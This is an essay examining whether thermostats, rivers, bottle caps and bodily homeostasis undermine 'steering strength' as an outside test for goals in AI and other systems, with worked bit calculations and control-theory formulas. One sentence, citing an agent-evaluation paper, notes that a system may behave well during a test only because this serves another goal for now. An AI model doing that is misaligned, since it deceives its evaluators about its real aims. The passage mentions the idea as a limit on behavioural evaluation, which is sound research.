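# Do thermostats and homeostats undermine steering strength as a test for goals?

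## What is the steering test for goals, and why do thermostats threaten it?

A thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. A person saving for a house puts aside part of her pay every month, and if her car breaks down in March, she spends less in April. Both bring about a result that would otherwise have been unlikely, and both make up for setbacks on the way. The saver clearly has a goal, which is to buy a house. The obvious candidate for the thermostat's goal is a room at 20°C, but a thermostat doesn't seem to be the kind of thing that has goals.

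To apply the steering test for goals, an observer ignores what is inside a system and looks for outcomes that it reaches from many starting points and despite disturbances. The system's steering strength is greater if this set of outcomes is small compared with what would have happened otherwise, and if the system reaches it reliably. The hope is that strong steering reveals goals. But thermostats steer strongly, as do many of the mechanisms that keep a human body alive and, on some measures, rivers. If none of these has goals, the test is detecting something other than goals.

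A thermostat is a control loop, a mechanism that senses a variable, compares it with a reference value called the set point, and acts to reduce the difference. On an oven, the set point is the temperature on the dial. Control loops keep a variable near the set point, though not always exactly at it. Weinberger (2025) points out in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that even the Watt governor, the textbook device for regulating a steam engine, lets the engine's speed shift a little with its workload. He thinks this matters to a dispute about whether set points are a system's own goals or something that people read into it.

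Homeostasis is how a living body keeps variables such as temperature and blood acidity within limits, for example by sweating on a hot day.

The goal bearer is the one to whom a goal properly belongs. When a cook uses a kitchen timer to get the eggs right, the cook is the goal bearer and the timer is a tool. Some goals also serve other goals. If the saver wants the house for its own sake, the house is a terminal goal, and a full savings account is an instrumental goal, which she pursues because it helps her get the house.

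### Where the test comes from

The idea goes back to blog posts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, published in 2008. One of these, *Optimization*, uses the example of a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the ways to arrange the car's atoms would produce a working vehicle, so whatever produced the Corolla hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possible arrangements. Yudkowsky proposes measuring the power of a mind, or of anything that works like one, by how small a target it can hit, given its preferences.

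*Belief in Intelligence* (2008), another of his posts, explains why this is useful to an observer. Thinking about goals helps when the outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it. Someone playing chess against Garry Kasparov can predict that he will win without being able to predict his moves. Similarly, a passenger in an unfamiliar city can predict that the car will arrive at the airport without being able to predict which way the driver will turn at each junction.

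A month after *Optimization*, Yudkowsky argued in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence that some optimization process produced it, because the measure is how surprising the outcome would be if nothing were optimizing for it. But after thirty coin tosses, anyone can claim that a mind wanted exactly that string of heads and tails. Yudkowsky therefore accepts talk of preferences only if it makes the whole description of events shorter. If a coin always lands heads, there is no need to say that it wants to, since "it always lands heads" already describes its behavior.

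In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would be fatal to humanity. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, divides the work of intelligence into two parts. Prediction means assigning high probability to what then happens. There is roughly one good way to score predictions, by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the truth, so minds that start from the same information tend to agree more as they get better at predicting. Steering means bringing about some outcomes and not others. Getting better at steering doesn't make minds agree on which outcomes to bring about, and two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally good. Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination a free parameter, meaning that how well a system steers doesn't determine where it steers.

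They support the division with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from decision theory. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or behaves as though it had probabilities for what will happen and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much it is worth. Evidence can show that the probabilities are wrong, but the theorem doesn't limit which outcomes the utility function may favour.

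So an observer can't infer a system's destination from its competence and has to look at where things end up. Yudkowsky and Soares also define intelligence by the work it does, regardless of what is inside the system, just as a rocket engine and a hamster wheel both count as engines because of the work they do. They treat wanting in much the same way. *Learning to Want*, another page of the supplement, says an AI wants something if it will reliably steer the world towards certain outcomes, whatever it does or doesn't feel.

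### Why anyone would want an outside test

You can ask a person what their goals are, or read the code of a simple program, but neither method works in any straightforward way for a trained neural network, which consists of a huge number of numerical weights adjusted by training, with no goal written among them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe two approaches to the problem. In the behavioural approach, researchers watch what the system does and test whether assuming that it pursues some goal predicts its actions well. In the mechanistic approach, they train a second, simpler program to pick out signs of goals from the network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that either approach can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because such fine distinctions between goals are possible. For example, a mouse that heads for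 the cheese may be after this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger.

Watching behaviour is still the natural place to start. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) start there in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, but they warn that behaviour can mislead in two ways. A system may be unable to reach its goal, which would look like not having the goal. Or it may behave well during a test because doing so serves some other goal for the time being.

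A test for goals also risks finding them everywhere. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) observes that a rock can be credited with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. The steering test has a decent answer. The rock would look like a rock whatever it did, so its score is zero. The test avoids being empty because it compares what happens with a baseline, the spread of outcomes to expect without the steering.

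### Two claims

People who use steering to find goals may be making either of two claims. The detection claim is that strong steering shows that a system has goals. The location claim is that a system's terminal goals are the outcomes towards which its steering is most concentrated. A system's steering could show that it has goals and still mislead us about what they are.

Yudkowsky's posts come close to the detection claim. They don't assert the location claim, and one example in *Optimization* counts against it. If you found alien machinery in space with superb superconducting cables, you could tell that something had optimized the cables without knowing what the electricity was for. The strongest signs of steering would be in a part that was only a means to some other end. The location claim is still tempting, because if steering reveals goals at all, it is natural to think that the strongest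 steering reveals the ones that matter most.

An experiment by Arghal and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell a means from an end. They had a small language model from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B, move through a grid towards a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model first had to fetch a key. It got the key and reached the goal square in every run, so reliability alone couldn't show which was its real aim. When the researchers removed the door, the model still reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs but picked up the now useless key in only 17%. Changing the environment helped distinguish the means from the end, but not completely, because when there were two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked it up about two thirds of the time.

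The same difficulty arises with people. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her choice doesn't show whether she prefers the taste of vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. The paper proves that a common method of inferring what people want from their choices can confuse these two kinds of reason. The method assumes that people choose each step for its own worth. If they look ahead instead, then with unlimited data on choices between single steps, the method learns how good each situation is as a position to continue from. In the paper's toy model, a machine that acts on the result stays forever in an intermediate state that is bad in itself, and never goes on to the end that made the state worth entering.

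### The objection

The thermostat threatens the detection claim. The argument runs:

1. If strong steering shows that a system has goals, then everything that steers strongly has goals.
2. A thermostat steers strongly.
3. A thermostat has no goals.
4. So strong steering does not show that a system has goals.

The second premise seems true. In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a thermostat that keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F under a fairly wide range of conditions. Two strips of different metals bend together as they warm, and the bending trips a switch, so nothing inside the thermostat needs to represent the temperature as a number.

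The argument depends most on its third premise, which is disputed. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, note that some accounts would count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent, and reply that most people would not want to. This reply appeals to intuition, but facts also support it. As the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement notes, a thermostat predicts nothing and does not search for actions that would lead to a preferred result. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it keeps the heater running indefinitely. The engineer who designed it did have a prediction in mind, which suggests that the goal belongs to the engineer or the householder, and that the thermostat is like the kitchen timer. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares also call the thermostat's behaviour "wantlike", and they would probably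 not accept the third premise as it stands.

A defender might instead challenge the first premise by saying that steering is only evidence of goals, and that evidence can survive a few exceptions, just as smoke is a sign of fire even though theatres have smoke machines. But thermostat-like processes are all over the chemistry of living things, so the exceptions are not few. Evidence also favours one hypothesis over another only if it is likelier under the first. If a room stays within a degree of 20°C all winter, that is strong evidence that something is regulating it. But a regulator with a goal and a regulator without one would keep the room there about equally often, so the observation is almost no evidence of which kind it is. A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* made a related complaint that we must compare how likely the actual outcome is without optimization with how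 likely it is with it, because the first probability alone is not enough.

Philosophers faced a version of this problem before AI researchers did. One tradition, inspired by cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, held that a system is goal-directed if it can reach the same state by different routes and corrects for whatever pushes it off course. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau objects that a marble in a bowl meets this standard, since it returns to the bottom from any side. Ernest Nagel, who defended the approach, tried to exclude such cases by requiring that independent variables govern the system. Bedau replied with a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, which adds an independent variable but surely no goal. But he also counts the regulation of water in a mammal's blood as goal-directed, so his examples don't settle whether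 a thermostat is.

Regulation inside a body threatens the location claim:

1. If the location claim is true, a person's terminal goals are the outcomes towards which her steering is most concentrated.
2. Her steering is most concentrated on bodily variables such as temperature and blood acidity.
3. Keeping those variables within limits is not her terminal goal.
4. So the location claim is false.

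The saver may give up on the house, or change her mind and move abroad. Her body will still hold its temperature near 37°C, but nobody would conclude that she had wanted this all along. It is also unclear whether the regulation has a goal of its own. Goldstein (2024), in *Linking the Extended Autonomic System with the Homeostat Theory*, writes that no one knows what the goals of homeostatic systems are. The second premise is the weak one, because it counts what her kidneys and sweat glands do as her steering, and she may not be the right goal bearer for that.

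The objection has four main answers. One is to accept that thermostats have goals of a minimal kind. Another is to require flexibility, the ability to find new means to the same end when the old means fail, as the saver does when she takes a second job. A third is to require generality, or success at reaching ends across many different environments. The last is to require an internal model, a part of the system whose states stand for the world and which the system can use to predict what will happen.

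## How strongly do thermostats, rivers and bottle caps steer?

To put a number on steering, Yudkowsky needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst and a way of counting them. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he counts the outcomes at least as good as the one that came about, divides by the number of all possible outcomes, and turns the fraction into bits:

steering strength in bits = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

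Each extra bit halves the size of the target. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 blog post that looks for improvements on the formula, gives the example of a system that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two outcomes in eight are at least that good, so the score is 2 bits. In *How to measure optimisation power*, an online discussion from 2012, a result that only one random try in a million would match scores 19.9 bits.

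The thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F. Suppose that without it the house would be equally likely to be at any temperature from 20°F to 100°F. A thermostat has no built-in ranking of temperatures, so suppose also that all temperatures inside the band are equally good and better than any outside it. The band covers 4 of the 80 degrees, or one twentieth of the range, so one reading inside it scores log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits. That is slightly more surprising than four heads in a row. On the same assumptions, a laboratory incubator that held its temperature to within a tenth of a degree either way would score 8.6 bits.

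The score depends heavily on what we assume about the uncontrolled house. In a mild climate, where the house would be in the band half the time anyway, the same thermostat scores 1 bit. If the house would be in the band only one day in a thousand, it scores about 10 bits. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* has a similar worry about tacos, which are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. Someone who wants a taco equally badly in both places gets very different scores because the surroundings differ.

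A score in bits is also a poor measure of how sophisticated a system has to be. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compares subtracting one number from another with finding true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. Any calculator can do the subtraction, but nobody knows a fast general method for solving the formula. Yet the two problems can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, and then both solutions earn the same score. So a thermostat's score, high or low, wouldn't show whether it is too simple to have goals.

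### Counting days and dividing outcomes

A single reading is an odd thing to score, because a thermostat is meant to keep the temperature in the band over time. Suppose someone reads the temperature once a day for a thousand days, finds it in the band every time, and treats the readings as independent. Without the thermostat, the chance of this would be (1/20)^1000, which gives a score of about 4,300 bits. By this count, the thermostat's score passes that of the one-in-a-million result on the fifth day.

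The readings wouldn't be independent, because a house at 72°F on Monday will probably be near that on Tuesday, with or without a thermostat. Suppose an uncontrolled house in the band on one day had a 90% chance of being there the next. Each day after the first would then add only 0.15 bits, and the thousand days would total about 156 bits. That is much less than 4,300 but still well above 20, and it would grow with each further day in the band.

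Dividing by the number of readings would stop the score from rising with time, but it is not obvious what to divide by when a person spends years saving for one house. Yudkowsky raises a version of this problem with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue was a single achievement for its programmers, however many games it played, but each game is a new problem for the machine itself. He concludes that people are impressed by a more complicated quantity than optimization power. Similarly, the thermostat's 4,300 bits may be the result of one afternoon's work by an engineer.

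The score also depends on how the observer divides up the outcomes. If there are two, comfortable and uncomfortable, and they count equally, the thermostat scores 1 bit per reading. With five equally weighted outcomes (freezing, cold, comfortable, warm and hot), it scores 2.3 bits. It scores 4.3 bits only if each degree is a separate outcome and all degrees count equally.

The result also depends on which variable we score. A thermostat makes indoor temperature vary less by making fuel use vary more. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement imagines a scientist who studies houses with thermostats without knowing about thermostats. The scientist finds that cold weather has no visible effect on how warm the houses are, although it makes them burn more gas. If this scientist scored the gas meter, the thermostat would seem to be spreading outcomes out. Yudkowsky thinks something like this is true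 of all optimization. By the second law of thermodynamics, anyone who brings order to the things they care about has to put disorder somewhere else, for example into waste heat. This is awkward for a test that is supposed to find out which variables a system's preferences are about, though it isn't a problem if we already know.

### What to compare a river with

Rain that falls on the slopes around a mountain lake runs down into the lake. Suppose the lake covers a thousandth of the area that drains into it. A drop placed at random in that area would land in the lake one time in a thousand, so each drop that gets there scores about 10 bits. This is more than twice the thermostat's score for a reading, and many drops reach the lake.

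If the baseline includes gravity and the shape of the land, and we ignore evaporation, we would expect practically all the rain to end up in the lake. When it does, the score is about zero, even though the formula and the river are the same in both calculations.

Yudkowsky's own baseline is a world in which nothing is optimizing. It gives most people the answer they want about rivers, as long as they have already decided that gravity acting on water isn't an optimization process, which is the kind of decision the measure was supposed to help with.

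*Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the baseline an explicit part of the formula. It uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system doesn't act or takes some default action, instead of a count of outcomes. The score is −log₂ of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. The post also averages this score over the possible outcomes when the system acts, so reliability affects the result. A thermostat that keeps the house in the band nine days out of ten scores 4.3 bits on each good day and zero on the bad one, or 3.9 bits on average.

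Its sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), describes the default distribution as the state of affairs before the system optimizes, or in a world where it doesn't. These can be very different for a thermostat. Suppose a house is at 72°F when someone installs a thermostat one night, and is still at 72°F the next morning, but would have been freezing by dawn without it. The thermostat has done nothing compared with the night before, but a great deal compared with a world without it. The second comparison seems fairer, since a thermostat mostly keeps things as they are.

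The same two posts also tried to account for how much better one outcome is than another, not just their order. One attempt measured each outcome's value relative to the worst possible outcome, but adding a bad enough outcome, even one with no chance of happening, could make the score arbitrarily low. The sequel reports evidence against the hope that optimization will get a mathematical theory like Claude Shannon's theory of information.

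One commenter on the first post said that choosing the default distribution was "the entire problem". Another pointed out that nothing a system did would surprise someone who knew everything about it, so nothing would ever count as an optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* similarly noted that a program can now play provably correct checkers, and suggested that by Yudkowsky's reasoning, playing checkers must take no more optimization power than water needs to run downhill.

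The reply is that we should leave the optimizer out of the baseline, even if we know it is there. I might expect the thermostat to work, but the relevant probability is that of a warm house without it. This seems right, and it suggests that we should remove the system being tested and leave everything else in place. Without the thermostat, the house gets cold, but if we fill in the river's channel, the rain still runs downhill. So the thermostat scores 4.3 bits and the river scores roughly zero.

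Unfortunately, the rule's result depends on what we call the system. We could test the valley instead of the river. Taking away the valley means flattening the land, and then the water would spread out. By this rule the valley steers water about as strongly as the river seemed to when the baseline left out gravity, yet few people would say that valleys have goals.

Baselines matter even more for the location claim, which takes the strongest steering as the guide to terminal goals. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* proposed scoring a system against every possible goal to see which came out highest. The same commenter then noticed that everyone would turn out to have the goal of making sure that the laws of physics hold, and would be achieving it perfectly. Someone has to choose to put physics into the baseline to remove this goal from the list.

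### Valleys, dams and closed basins

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a large basin of attraction into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint treats the system as a whole and doesn't divide it into a part that optimizes and a part that gets optimized. He mainly asks whether the system would still have reached the target set if someone had interfered, whereas Yudkowsky asks how improbable the final state was.

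One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong result after such a change. Another example is a team building a house, because if someone takes down a wall overnight, the team puts it back up. Billiard balls and satellites are not examples. If you move one ball while the balls are rolling, they all come to rest somewhere else, and a satellite stays in its new orbit after a push.

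A ball in a valley meets the definition because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if it is shoved on the way. The thermostat meets it too, if we take the system to be the house, the thermostat, the heating and cooling, and the fuel. The basin of attraction contains every indoor temperature from which the equipment can recover, the target set is the band from 70°F to 74°F, and opening a window is a disturbance. The fuel eventually runs out, so Flint suggests either assuming an outside supply of power or asking only what the system does up to some fixed time. The second option makes the time span part of the definition, as it was part of the score in bits.

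Rivers also count as optimizing systems, since a river is like a ball rolling into a valley, only more complex. But Flint distinguishes weak optimizing systems from strong ones by how many kinds of disturbance they are robust to. A barrier across the slope stops the ball, but if the system also includes a robot that aims to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift it over. Flint thinks there is a continuous gradient from the ball to the robot.

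If we build a dam across a river, the water rises behind it until it spills over the top or flows round the side, and then carries on towards the sea. The water is still only flowing to the lowest place it can reach, as it was before, although getting past the dam makes it look more like the robot than the ball. More water keeps arriving from upstream, so the lowest place it can reach is eventually on the other side of the dam.

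The Great Salt Lake in Utah is a clearer example, because it has no outlet. Rivers run into it and the water stays there until it evaporates. If those rivers were steering towards the sea, they would be failing badly, because hills trap their water about 1,280 metres above sea level. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement makes a similar distinction. A rock that rolls down a hill isn't behaving as though it wants anything, but Yudkowsky and Soares would start to call an object's behaviour wantlike if it kept changing course to avoid high ravines where it would get stuck, so that it could get all the way to the bottom.

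So a closed basin is good evidence that rivers don't aim at the sea. Rivers still count as optimizing systems on Flint's definition, because he allows a system to have several resting places, as a ball does in a valley with several dips. A thermostat can also fall short. On a cold enough night the heating can't keep up, and the house gets stuck below the band, much as the water gets stuck in Utah. The real difference seems to be that the thermostat burns fuel to push heat against the direction it would otherwise flow, while the river follows gravity. A baseline that includes gravity captures this difference, but Flint's definition doesn't.

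Ranking by robustness may not put the thermostat above the river either. Flint observes that adding a robot to the valley adds new ways to fail, since a tiny change to the robot's memory could stop it working, while hardly any tiny change would stop a ball from rolling. Similarly, a stuck switch disables a thermostat, and a river has no comparable part to break.

A review of the essay objects that the definition only describes what mathematicians who study dynamical systems call an attractor, a connection that Flint himself points out. The reviewer adds that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that reaches its target from anywhere in the basin will also reach it after any push that leaves it inside the basin. The reviewer also objects that the definition covers too much, including bacteria and runaway global warming. Flint isn't offering a test for goals, for which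 this would be a serious problem. He says that a tree is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent, and he would presumably say the same about a river.

### Bottle caps, and a Go player with a backup

The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan described a problem for measures that compare what happens with what would have happened without the system, using an example that his fellow researcher Abram Demski had thought of. Screw a cap onto a bottle of water. Without the cap, the water would evaporate or spill, and with it, the water stays in. So the cap seems to be steering the water towards staying in the bottle. (Filan's other example is a liver, without which its owner would make less money.)

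A bottle cap's steering score can be absurdly high, depending on how outcomes are counted. Half a litre of water contains about 1.7 × 10²⁵ molecules. If each would otherwise be equally likely to be inside or outside the bottle, a cap that keeps them all in scores one bit per molecule, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ bits. A thermostat that scored 4.3 bits a day would need far longer than the age of the universe to match that. If the only outcomes are a full bottle and one that isn't full, and they count equally, the cap scores 1 bit. Yudkowsky could exclude the cap because "it's a rigid lid" is a simpler description than anything about preferences, but the score alone doesn't exclude it.

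Flint answers that the cap keeps the water in the bottle only if the water is already there. The basin of attraction is therefore no larger than the target set, so the system never moves into the target set from outside it. A single molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. He compares the cap to a rock on a beach, which stays in one piece but doesn't assemble itself from a wide range of other arrangements.

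This rules out the cap, and it sensibly distinguishes holding something in place from bringing it back. But it wouldn't rule out a door on a spring, which is hardly a better candidate for having goals than a bottle cap. The door ends up shut from any starting angle, and if someone pushes it open, it shuts again.

Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* later gave a case that goes wrong in the other direction, borrowing an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In a Frankfurt-style case, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to. She seems responsible even though she couldn't have done otherwise.

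In Filan's version, someone is playing Go well, thinking through each move to find the one most likely to win. He doesn't know that Shin Jinseo, one of the best players in the world, is standing behind him and would take over and do even better if he died or started to play badly. Suppose Shin would win 99 games in 100. Then winning has a default probability of 99%, and the player scores only about a hundredth of a bit for winning, though he worked hard to do it. His presence makes his side less likely to win, but he obviously isn't trying to lose.

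Thermostats can have backups too. If a house has two thermostats, each able to keep it warm alone, removing either one leaves the temperature in the band, so each scores zero. But if both are removed, the house freezes. Flint's definition avoids this problem because it depends on whether the whole system reaches its target, and Filan thinks it gives the right answer about the Go player, at least against a weaker opponent. However, the definition doesn't identify which part of the system is responsible.

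A commenter defends the low score. He argues that if the player wanted his side to win, he should have let Shin play, so he fell short. If he wanted to win by himself, he steered towards that very effectively. I don't think this quite works, because the player doesn't know Shin is there, and the commenter admits that mistakes of this kind are a problem. In a hypothetical case, Alice has spent her life in a room with a button and has excellent evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, when in fact it destroys them. She presses it regularly because she loves paintings, but if we judged her goal by the results, we would say she wants to destroy them.

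The commenter's solution is to average over all the worlds that Alice might be in, given her evidence. In most of those worlds the button makes paintings. But this requires deciding how likely each world is. If we use the same probabilities for everyone, people who start from different ones will look foolish. If we use Alice's, we have to get them from her, and we are no longer testing her from the outside. A thermostat whose thermometer is stuck at 67°F raises a smaller version of the same problem, because its results would suggest that it was aiming for an unbearably hot house.

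### How much a sensor can add

We can set a baseline without imagining the system gone by asking how well anything could have done without sensing the state of what it controls. Engineers call control without such sensing open-loop, as with a hand brake, which does the same thing however fast the car is going. A thermostat is closed-loop because its action depends on the temperature. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much better closed-loop control can be.

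They measure success by entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about a system's state, in bits. If a house is equally likely to be in any of twenty temperature bands, its entropy is log₂(20), or 4.3 bits. If it is certain to be in one particular band, its entropy is zero. The limit is:

entropy reduction with sensing ≤ largest entropy reduction possible without sensing + information from the sensor

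The last term is the mutual information between the system and the controller, or how much you would learn about the system's initial state by seeing what the controller does.

Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. The controller can leave it alone or flip it. Without seeing the switch, the controller achieves nothing, because a random switch is just as random after a flip. If the controller can see the switch, it can flip only the 1s, so the switch always ends up at 0 and one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. With a sensor that is wrong a tenth of the time, the information drops to 0.53 bits, and so does the reduction in entropy.

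The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) groups cases by the action the controller takes after the sensor reading. Within each group the action is fixed, so the controller does what a blind one could have done, but to a system whose state is already less uncertain. It therefore can't beat the best blind controller within any group. Its whole advantage comes from the grouping, and that advantage can't exceed the information used to group the cases. The blind figure has to be the best over all possible starting conditions because the sensor reading, in effect, gives the controller a new starting condition.

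The 2004 paper applies the limit to a controller that pushes a variable back by the distance it appears to be from its target. The sensor detects only which cell of a grid the variable is in. If the range is 80 degrees and each cell is 4 degrees wide, the sensor supplies 4.3 bits and the entropy falls by 4.3 bits, so the controller uses all the information. A household thermostat can only heat, cool or do nothing, so each reading supplies at most log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits. If heating and cooling only shift the temperature by fixed amounts, they don't narrow the range without sensing, so the thermostat needs at least three readings to bring an unknown temperature into the band.

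A deep cellar also stays at nearly the same temperature all year, without a sensor. The surrounding earth keeps the temperature steady, so all of the reduction in entropy belongs to the blind part of the formula. *Proof Explained*, a blog post about the theorem, describes the extreme case, an environment that ends up in the same state wherever it started and whatever anyone does. All the uncertainty disappears, but not because of a controller. The river is close to this case, and so is the bottle cap, in that it achieves whatever it does without sensing anything.

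This supports the steering test, because a system that reduces entropy by more than any blind controller could must be using information about its surroundings, and an observer can know this without looking inside the system. But the inference can be weak in practice. *Proof Explained* has a guessing game with strings of five binary digits, in which the player sees four of the digits. The player reduces the entropy by 2.17 bits, but a blind player could reduce it by 1 bit from the right starting point, so the theorem guarantees only that the player used at least 1.17 bits of information, when it actually used 4.

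The larger limitation is that having information isn't the same as having a goal. Entropy also doesn't depend on which outcome a system brings about, so a controller that kept the house at exactly 20°F would score as well as one that kept it at exactly 72°F.

### Which measures let which systems in

The four ways of measuring give different verdicts on the river and the cap. The figures below use the assumptions made above.

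| Measure | Thermostat | River | Bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits, if outcomes are equally likely | 4.3 per reading | 10 per drop | 1.7 × 10²⁵, counting molecules |
| Bits, compared with a world without the system | 4.3 per reading | About 0 | High, because an open bottle dries out |
| Movement from a large basin into a small target set | Yes | Yes | No |
| Entropy reduction beyond the best blind control | Yes | None | None |

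A steering test for goals can exclude the river by including gravity in the baseline, and the bottle cap by requiring a basin larger than the target. Requiring more than blind control could achieve excludes both. But the thermostat passes on every row, and it does best on the strictest one because it is built to sense and correct. Changing how we measure steering therefore doesn't answer the thermostat objection. A defender of the test has to either accept that thermostats have goals or require something besides strong steering.

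## Does the strongest steering in a body or layered machine mark its goals?

If the location claim is right, an observer can identify the goals of the woman saving for a house by comparing how tightly she controls different things. The things she controls most tightly are all inside her body.

*Thermal mapping*, a review of ways to measure body temperature, gives the normal range as 36.5°C to 37.5°C. *Infrared Thermography in Wound Care, Surgery, and Sports Medicine* gives 36.1°C to 37.2°C and notes that it can vary with age, activity and time of day. Blood acidity also stays in a narrow band. The pH scale runs from 0 for strong acids to 14 for strong alkalis, and *Overview of Acid-Base Balance* (Lewis, 2025) gives the normal range for blood as about 7.35 to 7.45. A blood pH that stays below 7.0 can be fatal, according to Indiana University's *Disorders of acid-base balance*.

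The body keeps the acidity of blood steady against very large disturbances. Hydrogen ions make a liquid acidic, and Merck Manuals' *Acid-Base Regulation* gives their typical concentration in blood as 37 to 43 nanomoles per litre, or a pH of 7.43 to 7.37. Burning carbohydrates and fats produces at least 15,000 millimoles of carbon dioxide a day, and each molecule can release a hydrogen ion when it reacts with water. A day's carbon dioxide can therefore release about 75 million times as many hydrogen ions as are free in five litres of blood.

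People control their careers and savings much more loosely than their bodies control hydrogen ion concentration. Someone who sets out at eighteen to be a surgeon may end up running a hospital or selling insurance. A saver would be doing well to keep her bank balance within 7.5% of her plan for a year, while her lungs and kidneys keep her hydrogen ion concentration that steady for decades.

Scores in bits give the same impression. Suppose an unregulated body were equally likely to be at any temperature from 0°C to 40°C. Staying within a one-degree band would then score 5.3 bits. If every blood pH from 0 to 14 were equally likely, staying between 7.37 and 7.43 would score 7.9 bits. If the saver's balance after five years were equally likely to be anything from $0 to $80,000, having at least the $40,000 she needs for a house deposit would score 1 bit. The test would therefore rank blood acidity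 first among her goals, temperature second and the house last.

The order of the bodily variables depends on the assumptions. No living person's blood would have a pH of 1, and if unregulated blood realistically ranged from pH 6.5 to 8, acidity would score 4.6 bits and temperature would come first. If acidity were measured in equal steps of concentration instead of pH, it would score about 27 bits over the full scale. But the house comes last in all these calculations.

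### Tightness is not value

It is tempting to think that a system controls most tightly whatever matters most to it. A standard problem in control theory shows what is wrong with this. Let x be how far some variable is from its target, and suppose it changes like this:

dx = (ax + bu)dt + s dW

The number a determines how x changes on its own. If a is negative, x shrinks, as a hot drink cools to room temperature, and if a is positive, x grows. The controller's effort is u, and b is how much each unit of effort achieves. The last term represents random disturbances of size s. At every moment the controller incurs a penalty of qx² + ru², where q is the weight given to being off target and r is the weight given to effort.

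The policy with the lowest average cost in the long run is to make an effort proportional to the error. With the best choice of effort, errors die away at the rate k = √(a² + qb²/r). Disturbances raise the variance, which is the average squared distance from the target, at a rate of s². Corrections lower it at 2k times its current value. The two balance when

variance = s² / (2√(a² + qb²/r))

If the variable has no tendency of its own, a is zero and the variance is s²√r / (2b√q). The variance is therefore inversely proportional to b, the effectiveness of the actuator (the part that does the pushing, such as a heater), but only to the square root of q, the value placed on accuracy. Making the actuator ten times as effective cuts the variance to a tenth. The same reduction would result from making q a hundred times as large, the penalty on effort, r, a hundredth as large, or the disturbances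 about a third as large. An observer who sees only the narrower spread can't tell which of these changed.

The saver can adjust her savings only about once a month, when she is paid, and a broken car can undo several months of saving. Her breathing, which helps control her body's acidity, adjusts every few seconds. Suppose her body's means of controlling acidity were a thousand times as effective as her means of controlling her savings, with everything else equal. She would have to value her savings target a million times as highly to keep to it as closely as her body keeps to its acidity target. If a is strongly negative, a variable can be very steady even when nothing values it, like the temperature of a deep cellar.

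An observer who knew a, b and s could correct for all this by running the formula backwards:

q/r = ((s² / (2 × variance))² − a²) / b²

This improves on ranking outcomes by tightness, but it gives only the ratio of value to the cost of effort, so someone who cares a great deal looks the same as someone who doesn't mind hard work. It also assumes that the system weighs costs. When a is zero, any device that pushes back in proportion to the error behaves as the best controller would for some value of q/r. If a device made of a few springs and a valve pushes back with two units of effort for each unit of error, the ratio comes out as 4.

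### Loops inside loops

Engineers often build one control loop inside another, an arrangement called cascade control. In a heating system, for example, an outer loop can compare the room's temperature with 20°C and set a target temperature for the water in the radiators. An inner loop measures the water's temperature and adjusts the gas flame to hold it at that target. If the gas pressure drops, the water begins to cool and the inner loop opens the gas valve further, before anyone in the room could notice a difference.

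The inner loop has to be much faster than the outer one. Otherwise the outer loop would keep changing the water's target before the last change had taken effect, and the room would swing between too hot and too cold. So the engineer has good reason to control the water quickly and tightly. If someone opens a door, the room might drift by a whole degree over ten minutes while the water stays within half a degree of its target. The system then controls the water more tightly than the room, even though hot water is only a means of heating the room.

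A defender of the location claim could reply that ten minutes is too short. Over a winter, the water's target might range from 35°C on mild days to 70°C on the coldest nights, while the room stays between 19°C and 21°C. A long enough record of radiator and room temperatures would show less variation in the room, correctly marking the room's temperature as the goal.

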